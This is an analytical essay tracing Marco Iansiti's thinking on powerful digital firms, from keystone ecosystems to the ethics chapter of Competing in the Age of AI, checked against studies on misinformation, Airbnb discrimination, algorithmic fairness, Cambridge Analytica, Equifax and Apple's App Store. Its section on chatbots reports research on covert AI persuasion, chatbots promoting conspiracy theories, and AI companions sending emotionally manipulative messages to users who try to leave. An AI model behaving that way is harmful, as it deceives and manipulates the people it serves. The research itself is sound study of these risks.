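# Marco Iansiti on the ethics of digital scale: bias, privacy, security and platform control

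## Iansiti's ideas about powerful firms before 2020

Marco Iansiti is a professor at Harvard Business School who studies how digital technology changes the way companies work and compete. He trained as a physicist and co-founded Keystone Strategy, a consultancy for technology companies. His Harvard colleague Karim R. Lakhani studies innovation, open-source software and artificial intelligence (AI). In *Competing in the Age of AI*, Iansiti and Lakhani (2020) argued that the old limits on a company's growth no longer apply to firms run by software and AI. The eighth of the book's ten chapters is about the ethics of that growth and covers biased algorithms, privacy, security, and the power of a few companies over the many that depend on them.

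Iansiti had been writing about powerful companies since well before then, and his early view of them was a good deal sunnier.

### Keystone firms

Iansiti developed that early view with Roy Levien, then at the economics consultancy NERA. In *The Keystone Advantage*, Iansiti and Levien (2004) argue that Wal-Mart and Microsoft prospered because the thousands of firms around them did. Other people had put the two companies' success down to anything from predatory pricing to luck. The book's opening chapter, *Rethinking Networks*, describes how Wal-Mart tracked its sales in real time and shared the figures with suppliers such as Gillette and Procter & Gamble through a system called Retail Link. Microsoft similarly helped programmers by building standard interfaces into its operating systems, so a software company could write a program without worrying about the details of each machine.

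The term "keystone" comes from biology, where it describes a species whose removal damages a whole ecosystem, even though the species may make up only a small part of it. Iansiti and Levien's 2004 manuscript *Keystones and Dominators* gives the example of sea otters in the Pacific Northwest, which eat sea urchins. When the otters declined, the urchins multiplied and overgrazed the kelp, and the fish and other creatures that depended on the kelp declined too. The kelp returned when the otters did. Most species are not keystones, and an ecosystem can lose one of them with little further effect.

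In business, a firm with a keystone strategy keeps the network around it healthy because its own performance depends on that network. It offers a stable platform, a technology or service that other firms can build on, and leaves most of the building to them. The opposite is a dominator. Iansiti and Levien's biological example is purple loosestrife, an invasive plant that has replaced the other plants in many North American wetlands. *Building healthier business networks*, Leavy's (2005) review of the book, describes two ways for a firm to be a dominator. A firm can take over too many of the network's activities, as IBM did in the 1970s, or it can leave the activities to others and extract too much of the value, as Enron did. eBay, which built a new market on the internet at about the same time as Enron, shared more of the proceeds and did better.

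How would anyone tell a healthy network from a sick one? Iansiti and Levien propose three measures:

- **Productivity**: how well the network turns new technology into lower costs and new products.
- **Robustness**: how many of its members survive a shock, and how much of its structure stays in place.
- **Niche creation**: whether new kinds of business keep appearing in it.

They deliberately set aside the measures an economist or a competition regulator would probably use first, such as the number of firms or the amount of consumer choice. None of the three directly measures how the central firm and everyone else divide the gains. The idea of a firm that extracts too much value partly addresses this, but it's hard to say how much is too much. Leavy reports the book's case that Microsoft was a keystone because its share of the software sector's market value had rarely gone above 40 percent,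 compared with 80 percent for IBM in the computer industry of the 1970s. That separates Microsoft from IBM, but 40 percent is still a lot for a keystone, which is supposed to be a small part of its ecosystem.

Iansiti and Levien also responded to the worry that central firms sit on "choke points". They argued that a keystone that blocked the flow of information or value would weaken its own network, and a livelier network would displace it. In their view, the central firm therefore has a selfish reason to behave well. Leavy notes that keystones share the wealth because it is good strategy, not out of altruism. Iansiti and Levien's leading example was Apple, which for years refused to license its operating system, did most things itself, and lost out to the looser alliance of IBM, Microsoft and Intel.

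This argument holds only if unhappy partners have a rival network to join, and Iansiti himself gave a reason to doubt that they always do. In an opinion piece for eWeek, written soon after the book came out, he said that IBM and Microsoft had gained a "virtually unchallengeable" advantage from their partners' combined innovations. If he was right, the threat of displacement can't have been much of a check on either company.

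In their 2004 work, Iansiti and Levien make modest claims for the analogy. They say that nobody can derive a model of business from biology, and that the evidence has to come from business itself. A firm picks its strategy and can drop it, whereas an otter doesn't choose to be a keystone. In *Strategy as ecology* (2004), their article for *Harvard Business Review*, they wrote that a company may even play different roles in different parts of its business and change roles over time.

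### The hub economy

By 2017 the worry about choke points had become central to Iansiti's thinking. *Managing Our Hub Economy* (Iansiti and Lakhani, 2017), also written for *Harvard Business Review*, named eight "hub firms": Alibaba, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent. A hub firm sits at the centre of a network that many other firms must use to reach their customers. Iansiti and Lakhani granted that these companies create real value for users, but thought they were keeping a disproportionate and growing share of it, and that this could worsen inequality and even lead to social instability.

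Their explanation has three steps. The first is Moore's law, which says that computer processing power doubles about every two years. As a result, digital tools keep taking over or assisting more of what people do in every industry that uses computers. The second is Metcalfe's law, which says that a network grows more valuable as more users join. The usual reasoning is that the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of users. Ten users can form 45 pairs, while twenty can form 190. Economists call the resulting gain to each user a network effect. These first two steps benefit everybody, since cheap computing and bigger networks both create value.

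The third step in Iansiti and Lakhani's 2017 argument explains why value becomes concentrated in a few firms. It relies on the physicist Albert-László Barabási's finding that well-connected points in a growing network tend to attract still more connections. Iansiti and Levien had drawn on the same research in 2004, but to show that networks with hubs stand up well to random failures.

All this gives a hub a competitive bottleneck, a point of access to customers that one firm controls and others cannot easily avoid. The article's main example is Google's Android phone software. Billions of people use it, and a business that wants to reach them has to deal with Google, which can charge a fee on transactions and influence what information flows and who collects the data. The hub can then carry its advantage into another industry. Ant Financial, a payments company that grew out of Alibaba, used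 the data on Alibaba's existing customers to reorganise a good part of China's financial sector around itself, rather than simply offering consumers a better credit card.

Iansiti and Lakhani contrast traditional businesses with digital advertising platforms. Once a traditional business is big enough to be efficient, it gains little further advantage from adding customers, which leaves room for several competitors. On an advertising platform, they argue, the advantage keeps growing, because more users attract more ads, more ads allow better targeting, and better targeting makes each ad worth more. Such markets "tip" over time towards a small number of players.

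The smartphone market followed this sequence. For years, a dozen or so major manufacturers sold mobile phones in an ordinary product market and made healthy profits. Then Apple and Google introduced iOS and Android, which connected phones to a large number of apps. Each new app made its platform more attractive to buyers, more buyers attracted more developers, and a newcomer without apps had little chance. According to Iansiti and Lakhani, by 2017 Motorola, Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm had left the business, Apple and Google were taking most of the value, and most app developers and handset makers were getting modest returns at best. The example is awkward for the 2004 theory because Apple, the failed dominator of the personal computer era, had become one of the two winners.

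The article gives no profit figures for any of this, so the smartphone story illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The term "winner-take-all" also overstates the article's own examples, in which three companies (Apple, Google and Spotify) had come to dominate music and four were gaining ground in cloud computing. A few very large firms pose a different problem from a single monopolist, because they may still compete with each other. Iansiti and Lakhani know this, and several of their remedies depend on it.

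The remedy they develop most is multihoming, which means using several competing platforms at once to weaken the hold of each. Drivers and passengers already did this with ride-hailing apps, comparing Uber with Lyft, and the speaker maker Sonos made its products work with as many music services as it could. Companies can also back a weaker hub to keep a sector competitive, as Deutsche Telekom did when it chose Microsoft over Amazon as its cloud computing partner in Central Europe. They can also act together, as Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler did when they bought the mapping company Here so that Google and Apple would not control the maps in their cars. The open-source movement, in which programmers share code that anyone may use, had earlier produced Linux as a rival to Windows and Firefox as a rival to Microsoft's browser.

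These remedies vary widely in reach. Multihoming is easy when it takes two taps on a screen. But few people carry two phones, so Apple remains a bottleneck for app developers, who have to go through it to reach iPhone owners no matter how many Android users they also serve.

The remaining check is the hubs' own restraint. Iansiti and Lakhani return to the comparison with keystone species and ask the hubs to build "value sharing" into their business models, both for ethical reasons and in their own interest. Both disclosed that they had worked with some of the firms they discussed. They warn that governments will intervene if the hubs don't act, and they list failures that had already embarrassed these companies, including false news on Facebook and racial discrimination by hosts on Airbnb.

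They ask whether the trends behind the hub economy can be reversed and answer, "We believe not." Their remedies accept that hubs will exist, but call for more of them in each sector, better behavior from them, and resistance from the rest of the economy. The answer follows fairly directly from the three steps, since no company or government can stop any of them. It follows less clearly for any particular hub. The 2004 manuscript had argued that networks always have hubs but that individual hubs rise and fall.

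### What the 2020 book added

The 2017 article explains a hub's power by its position among other firms. *Competing in the Age of AI* adds an explanation based on how the firm itself operates. In the first chapter, Iansiti and Lakhani describe what they call a digital operating model, in which software and algorithms, instead of employees, carry out the main steps that deliver value to customers. People design the system, and computers then do the work as it comes in, such as setting a price on Amazon or deciding whether an Ant Financial customer qualifies for a loan.

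Complexity used to limit how much companies could grow. A bigger firm can usually offer more for less, but it is also harder to run. Queues lengthen, new employees get in each other's way, and quality slips at the overstretched factory. At some point these problems outweigh the advantages of size. Iansiti and Lakhani argue that a digital operating model removes this limit on scale (the number of users a firm serves), scope (the variety of things it offers them) and learning (the rate at which it improves from data). A company can copy a digital process for one more user at almost no cost and connect it to other digital services almost as cheaply. The process can also include algorithms that improve as they handle more data.

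Product suggestions are the clearest of their examples. In a shop, employees make the suggestions, so hiring, training and payroll limit how many the shop can make. Expertise doesn't transfer well either, since someone who is good at selling fishing rods may be no help with baby clothes. Amazon's system bases its suggestions on what earlier customers bought, which products they bought together, the features of the products and the characteristics of the customer. Each purchase adds to its data. Data on a customer's taste in books also helps it suggest videos or clothing, without the book and clothing departments having to coordinate.

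The chapter treats more data as simply better, a question Iansiti returned to in a 2021 paper. Its general statements also overstate how completely the limits have been removed. Iansiti and Lakhani point out that Amazon still employs many people, mostly for jobs that computers cannot yet do, such as picking oddly shaped items off warehouse shelves. Where a service still needs human workers, the old constraints on hiring and training presumably still apply. The argument is strongest for companies whose product is itself digital, such as a social network.

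Iansiti and Lakhani say that none of this requires very advanced technology. They distinguish "strong" AI, which could simulate human reasoning, from "weak" AI, which only has to do particular tasks that people used to do. They argue that weak AI is already enough to change what a firm is, and that the AI behind the growth of Facebook and Tencent wasn't "even all that sophisticated". If so, the risks don't depend on any future breakthrough.

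Iansiti and Lakhani write that the leaders of traditional companies faced a limited set of problems because their companies could only affect so much of the world around them. The difficulty of managing a large organisation held back both a company's growth and the damage it could do. Without that constraint, both can increase. They name privacy, cybersecurity, bias and fake news as the new threats, and conclude that the digital firm calls for new approaches to leadership, regulation "and even ethics".

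Iansiti and Lakhani outline Chapter 8, "The Ethics of Digital Scale, Scope, and Learning", in a single paragraph of the first chapter. They plan to cover digital amplification, algorithmic bias, data security and privacy, and "platform control and equity". Digital amplification is their name for the way digital networks and algorithms enlarge the effect of a message, a bias or a mistake. Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a system's outputs that comes from its data, design or objective. Platform control and equity concerns who holds power over a platform and how fairly they use it. Iansiti and Lakhani also promise to set out the resulting responsibilities of business leaders and regulators.

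## How scale spreads harm and bias, as argued in 2020 and tested since

Iansiti adapted part of Chapter 8 for an essay on LinkedIn in February 2020, which his consultancy republished as *AI is inadvertently fueling the ability to cause harm* (2020). The essay is mostly about digital amplification. It starts with a simple learning algorithm that earns a reward whenever people click or spend money. The reward doesn't depend on whether a post is true. If people click on posts that confirm a mistaken belief, the algorithm serves them more of the same and learns which other users are likely to respond. The software can adjust the message for each person in real time, and users pass it on to like-minded people at no extra cost. Cable television and radio audiences also mostly hear what they already believe, but broadcasters can't easily match that reach or tailor their message to each person.

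This account combines three mechanisms. A platform can carry the same message to more people, pick out those the message is most likely to sway, and learn from their reactions, so that the effect grows over time. An essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute defines algorithmic amplification similarly, as wider reach for content, among users generally or selected audiences, which people's reactions may then intensify.

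Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a false health claim misleads 1 percent of the people who see it. It misleads 100 of 10,000 viewers, or 10,000 of a million. This increase comes from reach alone, because the risk to each viewer hasn't changed. If the algorithm instead finds a million people who are three times as easy to mislead, the total rises to 30,000. If it then learns from their clicks and raises the rate by a tenth in each of five rounds, the rate reaches about 4.8 percent, and the claim misleads about 48,000 of the next million viewers.

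A service with two billion users reaches more people than one with two million, so the claim about reach hardly needs testing. The claims about targeting and feedback are stronger, because they imply that the technology makes each person more likely to come to harm.

### Vaccine misinformation

The essay's first evidence is letters that Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, sent to the heads of Google, Facebook and Amazon in February 2019. Anti-vaccination material was spreading on their services, and Schiff complained that the algorithms "are not designed to distinguish quality information from misinformation". By that April, US measles cases had reached their second-highest level since the country eliminated the disease in 2000. The measles figures show that Schiff had reason to worry, but neither they nor his letters show how much the algorithms contributed.

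Iansiti and Lakhani cite a study of 2.6 million Facebook users, *Polarization of the Vaccination Debate on Facebook* (2018). Schmidt, Zollo and colleagues collected the likes and comments on 298,018 posts from 243 public pages about vaccines, from January 2010 to May 2017. They sorted the pages into 145 that favoured vaccines and 98 that opposed them. They then scored each user by taking the likes on one side minus the likes on the other and dividing by the total, so someone with nine likes on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. Most users who had given at least ten likes scored at or near 1 or −1, which means nearly all their likes went to one side.

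Likes and comments don't record what people looked at, so the data can't show that these users looked only at posts that affirmed their beliefs, as the essay describes. The researchers also couldn't see how Facebook's algorithm ranked posts. People who seek out pages about vaccines may well hold firm views already, and they could have sorted themselves into two camps without the algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the anti-vaccine pages had more active users until about the end of 2015, after which the pro-vaccine pages overtook them. That result doesn't fit well with the idea of an ever-growing anti-vaccine movement.

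The Texas figures are weaker still as evidence about algorithms. At least 57,000 schoolchildren there had nonmedical exemptions from vaccination in 2018, twenty times as many as in 2003. But Texas widened its exemptions to include reasons of conscience in 2003, so the count would probably have risen a good deal even without social networks.

Giaccherini and Kopinska (2022) linked online talk to health more directly, by matching Italian tweets about vaccines from 2013 to 2018 with vaccine coverage and hospital admissions in each municipality. Their model also suggests a cause of polarization that has little to do with ranking. When a government makes vaccination compulsory, the average vaccination rate rises, but so does controversy, and users' opinions move further apart.

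### Airbnb and Kiva

Iansiti and Lakhani argue that digital systems can amplify bias even when nobody organises it. Their main example is a much stronger study, *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017), which used twenty Airbnb guest accounts that were identical except for the name. Ten had distinctively African American names, ten had distinctively white names, and none had a photo. In July 2015 the researchers randomly assigned these accounts to roughly 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, and used them to ask whether each host's listing was free on a particular weekend.

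Hosts accepted about 50 percent of the guests with white-sounding names and about 42 percent of those with African American-sounding names, a gap of 8 percentage points. The essay's "16 percent less likely" is the same gap as a share of the higher rate, since 8 is 16 percent of 50. It doesn't mean that 16 in every 100 Black guests lost a room because of their name.

The gap was about the same for cheap and expensive listings, for shared and entire homes, and for hosts with one property or several. It was much smaller, and possibly zero, among the 29 percent of hosts who had a recent review from an African American guest, which suggests that only some hosts discriminate. Edelman and colleagues estimate that turning a guest away cost the typical host $65 to $100 in revenue. They also note that the names may signal social class as well as race, and that their experiment can't separate the two.

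So discrimination on Airbnb was real. Whether Airbnb amplified it is another matter, because the experiment has no comparison group of landlords who let rooms in some other way. Edelman and colleagues do list gaps that other researchers found elsewhere:

| Decision | White people or names | Black people or names | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb host accepts a guest | 50% | 42% | 8 | 16% |
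| Employer calls back a job applicant | 10% | 6% | 4 | 40% |
| Lenders fund a loan on an online marketplace | 9% | 6% | 3 | 33% |
| Buyer makes an offer on an online classified ad | 62% | 56% | 6 | 10% |

The decisions are too different to rank, but nothing here suggests that Airbnb was unusually bad. Some online markets are clearly better than what they replaced. Black customers paid more than white ones at car dealerships, but a later study of online car purchases found no such difference. Amazon and Expedia leave sellers little room to discriminate because sellers agree in advance to take all buyers. Airbnb let each host see a guest's name before deciding whether to accept a booking, and Edelman and colleagues blame that design choice and suggest hiding guests' names.

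Airbnb is also an odd example of what algorithms do, because the hosts made the decisions. The platform provided reach, with two million listings by late 2015, and a page layout that made discrimination easy. The experiment offers no evidence of targeting or feedback.

In 2018 Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photo until they had accepted the booking. This can't have fully solved the problem, since the 2015 test accounts had no photos and the gap appeared anyway. By Airbnb's own count for 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in about 94 percent of booking attempts, and guests perceived as Black in about 91 percent. Those figures come from real bookings, not matched accounts, so they don't show how far the 2015 gap has closed.

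Kiva is a website where people lend small sums to borrowers in need. Borrowers post a picture and a few short paragraphs, and lenders choose among them. The essay says that researchers found Kiva to "exacerbate bias", but doesn't name the research. The reference may be to work by Christina Jenq, Jessica Pan and Walter Theseira, which Behavioral Scientist's *Is Charitable Giving a Beauty Contest?* describes. Pacific Standard's *Need a Loan?* reports that the three economists found that lenders appeared to favour borrowers who were more attractive, lighter-skinned and less obese. "Exacerbate" is a stronger claim, because it implies a comparison with charitable lending offline.

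Removing the photos might discourage people from using the site, so a later team that included Dean Karlan and Susan Athey looked at a milder remedy, according to an article in Kellogg Insight. They studied features of the photos that borrowers could control, such as whether to take them indoors or outdoors, and designed guidelines that any borrower could use but that would help disadvantaged groups most.

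### Experiments on social media feeds

None of the essay's examples isolates the effect of a ranking algorithm. To do that, researchers have to change the ranking for some users and not for others. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the first large attempt around the 2020 US election and published their first results in 2023. They put posts in date order for some users and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. The feeds changed considerably, but people's political attitudes hardly changed over about three months.

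This is real evidence against the idea that a feed quickly makes its users more extreme, but weaker evidence about what years of ranking do to a whole society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives two reasons. An algorithm may have already shaped which accounts a person follows, and a few weeks of different ranking won't undo that. People with altered feeds also still talk to friends whose feeds haven't changed, so comparing the two groups can miss effects that spread between users.

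More recent experiments do find effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 adults between July and October 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could re-rank their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Participants got either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives, four of which aimed to reduce polarization. The alternatives reduced polarization without lowering engagement. The engagement result matters for Iansiti and Lakhani's argument because it suggests that a company can reduce harm without losing its audience.

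The design shows that the normal rankings leave people more polarized than some other rankings would, but it can't show that they leave people more polarized than having no social media would. The social scientist Dean Eckles, quoted in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly warns that simply comparing two rankings of the same content can give a misleading picture of what an algorithm amplifies.

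*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studied feedback over time on a platform built for the research, because this is harder to do on a real one. People's choices changed the ranking, which changed what the next people saw. Compared with a neutral version, a ranking that rewarded engagement and personalised the results made the audience more polarised and led to more reading of extreme material. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to the loop that Iansiti and Lakhani describe. But the setting was artificial, and the experiment tested personalisation and engagement rewards together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

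### Persuasion by chatbots

In 2020, people worried about algorithms that choose among messages written by humans. A chatbot can write the message itself and answer objections, which should make targeting far more powerful.

In open argument, chatbots now persuade people more than expert humans do. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that a conversation with an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for the human persuaders. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

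Open argument is also a poor model of amplification, because users know that they are the target of persuasion and can leave. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what people fear from a platform. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

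Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. That seems right for the risk to any one user, but scale complicates it a little. If a shift of 1 point held across 100 million users, it would change a million minds, which could matter in a close vote. The harm would come from reach, with very little from targeting. This assumes that no rival chatbot is pushing the other way.

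In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reviewed experiments on AI persuasion, then looked for similar effects outside them and found no evidence of any. This is only moderately reassuring, because covert persuasion is hard to spot.

A company's instructions to a chatbot greatly affect how well it promotes conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the ones promoting the conspiracy as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Schiff complained in 2019 that nobody had designed the algorithms to take accuracy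 into account. For chatbots, at least, companies can do much to fix this by adding such an instruction.

Companies may prefer to optimise for something else, such as longer conversations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship and emotional support. According to a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they identified emotionally manipulative messages that appear when a user signals they are about to leave. A company that profits from keeping users talking has an obvious reason to allow such messages, whether its developers wrote them or the model learned them in training.

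### Bias inside the algorithm

On Airbnb and Kiva, the bias came from users. Chapter 8 then describes two ways that data can bias the algorithm itself.

Selection bias arises when a system's data doesn't represent the people a company uses it on. Amazon built a tool to screen job applicants and trained it mainly on the résumés of male engineers. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The chapter also reports an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that identifies a person's gender from a photo. The software was right about 99 percent of the time for white men but only 65 percent for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini suspected that the training photos were mostly of white faces.

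Labelling bias comes from the people who describe the data. In one large set of images, a worker had tagged a picture of a man and a woman as a woman talking to her boss. Experts also make mistakes, and a system trained on their labels will learn to repeat them. Iansiti and Lakhani's laboratory at Harvard found that dentists and facial surgeons missed about half of the dental disease visible in X-rays.

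In its discussion of labelling, the chapter wrongly includes a model that associated women with homemaking and the arts, and men with mathematics and engineering. That model had learned from ordinary, unlabelled text. The mistake matters more now than it did in 2020, because today's chatbots also learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, and better labelling would not remove a bias that is already in the language.

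Bias also comes from the objective that designers tell the system to maximise. Iansiti and Lakhani give the example of a news feed, which could aim for engagement, advertising revenue, accuracy or privacy. Each choice favours some content and some users, so even perfect data wouldn't make the feed neutral. They conclude that some bias is "virtually unavoidable" and that managers should choose objectives and data with care.

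The chapter's clearest example of amplification is in this part rather than the part about amplification. Researchers trained software on photos in which women appeared more often than men in cooking scenes, and the software associated women with cooking even more strongly than the photos did. The bias was measured both before and after the algorithm, unlike in the Airbnb, Kiva and Facebook studies.

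### Why the definition of bias is in dispute

Bias is harder to remove because people disagree about what it is. In an interview for The Enterprisers Project's *When algorithms rule*, Iansiti said that even the definition of bias "is often in debate". He didn't elaborate, but the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out a mathematical reason for the debate in 2017, in work on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

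A hypothetical lender uses an algorithm to flag applicants it predicts will fail to repay, and rejects everyone flagged. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would fail to repay, and in another group of 100, 20 would. The algorithm looks fair on two counts, because in both groups it catches 80 percent of the people who would fail to repay and 80 percent of its flags are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
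|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to lose a loan as a reliable borrower in the second. Nobody put a thumb on the scale. If *p* is the share of a group that would fail to repay, then:

share of good borrowers refused = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (wrong flags / correct flags) × share of bad borrowers caught

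This gives 1 × 1/4 × 0.8, or 20 percent, for the first group and 1/4 × 1/4 × 0.8, or 5 percent, for the second. The last two terms are the same for both groups, so the results must differ whenever *p* does, unless the algorithm makes no wrong flags.

The lender could equalise the refusals, but only by wrongly refusing more good borrowers or missing more bad ones. Suppose it still catches 16 of the 20 bad borrowers in the second group but now refuses 20 percent of the good ones there too. It then makes 16 wrong flags instead of 4, so only half of its flags in that group are correct, compared with 80 percent in the first. Another twelve reliable borrowers are refused loans, and nobody in the first group benefits. The lender could instead flag fewer people in the first group, but then it would miss more of those who won't repay. More data can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain and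 the groups differ, someone has to decide which kind of equality to aim for.

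## Privacy, security and platform control from 2020 to 2026

Iansiti and Lakhani also planned to cover privacy, security and platform control in Chapter 8. All three raise risks for the same reason that digital firms are valuable, which is that these firms combine their data and connect many people who need each other. One misuse of data, one security breach or one rule change can therefore affect everyone connected to the firm. In the essay that Keystone republished, Iansiti named Facebook and the credit bureau Equifax as central firms of this kind and said their problems were "potentially catastrophic".

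Iansiti and Lakhani's book advises firms to join up their data, which can make a breach worse. It contrasts a "siloed architecture", in which each department keeps its own systems, with a shared data platform. Seton Hall University's *a battle of the wits in the digital era* notes that the chapter on rebuilding the firm opens with a memo from Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos to his developers. In it, Bezos ordered every team to make its data available to the others through standard software interfaces. Silos waste data, but they also limit the damage from a breach, because an intruder who gets into one department's records doesn't automatically get the rest.

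Shared data doesn't have to be open to everyone, though. If every request goes through a known interface, the firm can check who is asking and refuse access, which is much harder when copies sit in many forgotten databases. Protection still depends heavily on what the interface lets people take, and Facebook's used to let them take a great deal.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook opened its platform to outside apps in May 2007. Developers could build games and quizzes that ran inside Facebook, and a user who installed one gave it access to their profile. The app could also collect information about the user's friends, who hadn't installed it and usually didn't know.

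In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to gather Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook later estimated that the consultancy may have obtained data on up to 87 million people, or more than 300 for each person who installed it. Facebook's software gave Kogan the same access it gave other developers, but he broke the company's rules by passing the data on.

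Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but gave existing apps another year. In December 2015 the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data. Facebook removed the quiz and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data, but it didn't tell the users. Most of them could only have found out after March 2018, when a former employee, Christopher Wylie, went to the press.

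| Who acted | When | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner | October 2018 | £500,000 | Failing to protect users' data |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | July 2019 | $5 billion | Breaking a 2012 order on privacy |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | July 2019 | $100 million | Misleading investors about the risk of misuse |
| Facebook users, in a class action | December 2022 | $725 million (settlement) | Sharing data with third parties without consent |

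The British fine was the maximum the law then allowed. The FTC's penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and it also covered other conduct, such as targeting ads with phone numbers that people had supplied for security.

In his 2020 interview with The Enterprisers Project, Iansiti included himself among the many who had been excited by the innovation that opening Facebook's platform would bring. "Very few of us were wise enough to understand the negative potential impact," he said, though he thought there was no longer any excuse.

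That may be true of business scholars, but regulators saw the problem early. Canada's privacy commissioner criticised Facebook in 2009 for giving outside developers too much access to profiles. In 2011 the FTC complained that information users had restricted to "Friends Only" still reached the apps their friends used. That complaint led to the 2012 order that Facebook later broke. Kogan collected his data after both warnings, so a lack of foresight explains little of what went wrong.

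The loss of privacy is well established, but it is less clear how much the data helped Cambridge Analytica, and any effect on elections has not been well established. When the UK Information Commissioner finished investigating in 2020, she reported that the company had mostly used well-known methods, and that some of its staff thought it exaggerated the power of those methods.

### Security, from Equifax to CrowdStrike

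People can at least choose whether to join Facebook, but most of the people in Equifax's files never chose to deal with the company, because it gets its records from lenders and other businesses.

On 7 March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a serious flaw in Struts, a free tool for building web applications. A fix was available, and Equifax's security team told staff to install it within 48 hours. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the team used an outdated mailing list, so the message didn't reach the people who should have installed the fix on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. A scan for the flaw also missed that website. Attackers got in on 13 May and stayed for 76 days.

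A House of Representatives committee reported that the attackers then found usernames and passwords stored in plain text and used them to get into 48 databases unrelated to the dispute website. Equifax failed to notice because a device that inspected its encrypted traffic had stopped working months earlier, when a security certificate expired. Staff renewed the certificate on 29 July and saw the suspicious traffic almost immediately.

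The attackers took personal data on about 147 million people, nearly half the US population, including names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and the states. The minimum is about $4 per person affected. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft.

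The Equifax breach only partly supports the worry about connected data. The dispute system dated from the 1970s, and the House committee blamed the complex, outdated technology Equifax had accumulated through acquisitions. A firm with one modern platform might have found and fixed the flaw within a day. But the GAO also faulted Equifax for not separating its databases, which is why one neglected website exposed so many people.

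Equifax installed its fix too late, but installing fixes in a hurry is also risky, because a poorly tested update can break the system it is meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. No attacker was involved, and the damage spread so widely because so many organisations depended on the same product.

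AI has made this trade-off harder by finding flaws faster, which gives companies more fixes to test and install. Delaying them has probably also become more dangerous, since attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws.

### Apple, Epic Games and the power to set the rules

A platform can respond to the Cambridge Analytica problem by letting fewer outsiders in, but the power to shut out careless apps also lets it shut out competitors. In January 2013 Facebook stopped Vine, Twitter's new video app, from helping people find their Facebook friends. Mark Zuckerberg approved the decision in an email that a UK parliamentary committee later published.

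A platform's owner can use this power in three main ways. It can charge a fee on each sale, and raise it once businesses have no alternative. It can put its own products first in search results, so that a rival has to buy advertising to reach customers it would otherwise have reached for free. It can also cut a business off, though it often doesn't have to, because a developer who depends on the platform will usually accept worse terms first.

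Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, challenged Apple's use of this power in August 2020. Apple took a 30 percent commission on most purchases inside iPhone apps and barred developers from telling users in the app about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. Epic offered players a discount for paying it directly. Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store the same day, and Epic sued.

Epic lost most of its case against Apple. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had more than 55 percent of the market for mobile game transactions and very high profit margins, but that Epic hadn't proved it was an illegal monopolist. So a company can control a competitive bottleneck, as the 2017 article uses the term, without breaking US monopoly law. She did order Apple, under California law, to let developers direct users to other ways of paying.

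Apple allowed the links in January 2024, but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through them, or 12 percent for small developers. On a $10 sale through a link, a developer who paid the 27 percent and about 3 percent to process the card payment kept $7, the same as inside the App Store. Hardly anyone had a reason to use the links, and Apple showed a warning screen to users who tried.

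In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and banned all commission on these purchases, which would leave the developer with about $9.70. In December an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a complete ban went too far. In August 2026 Apple proposed a 15 percent commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. If that rate applied to linked purchases, the developer would keep about $8.20.

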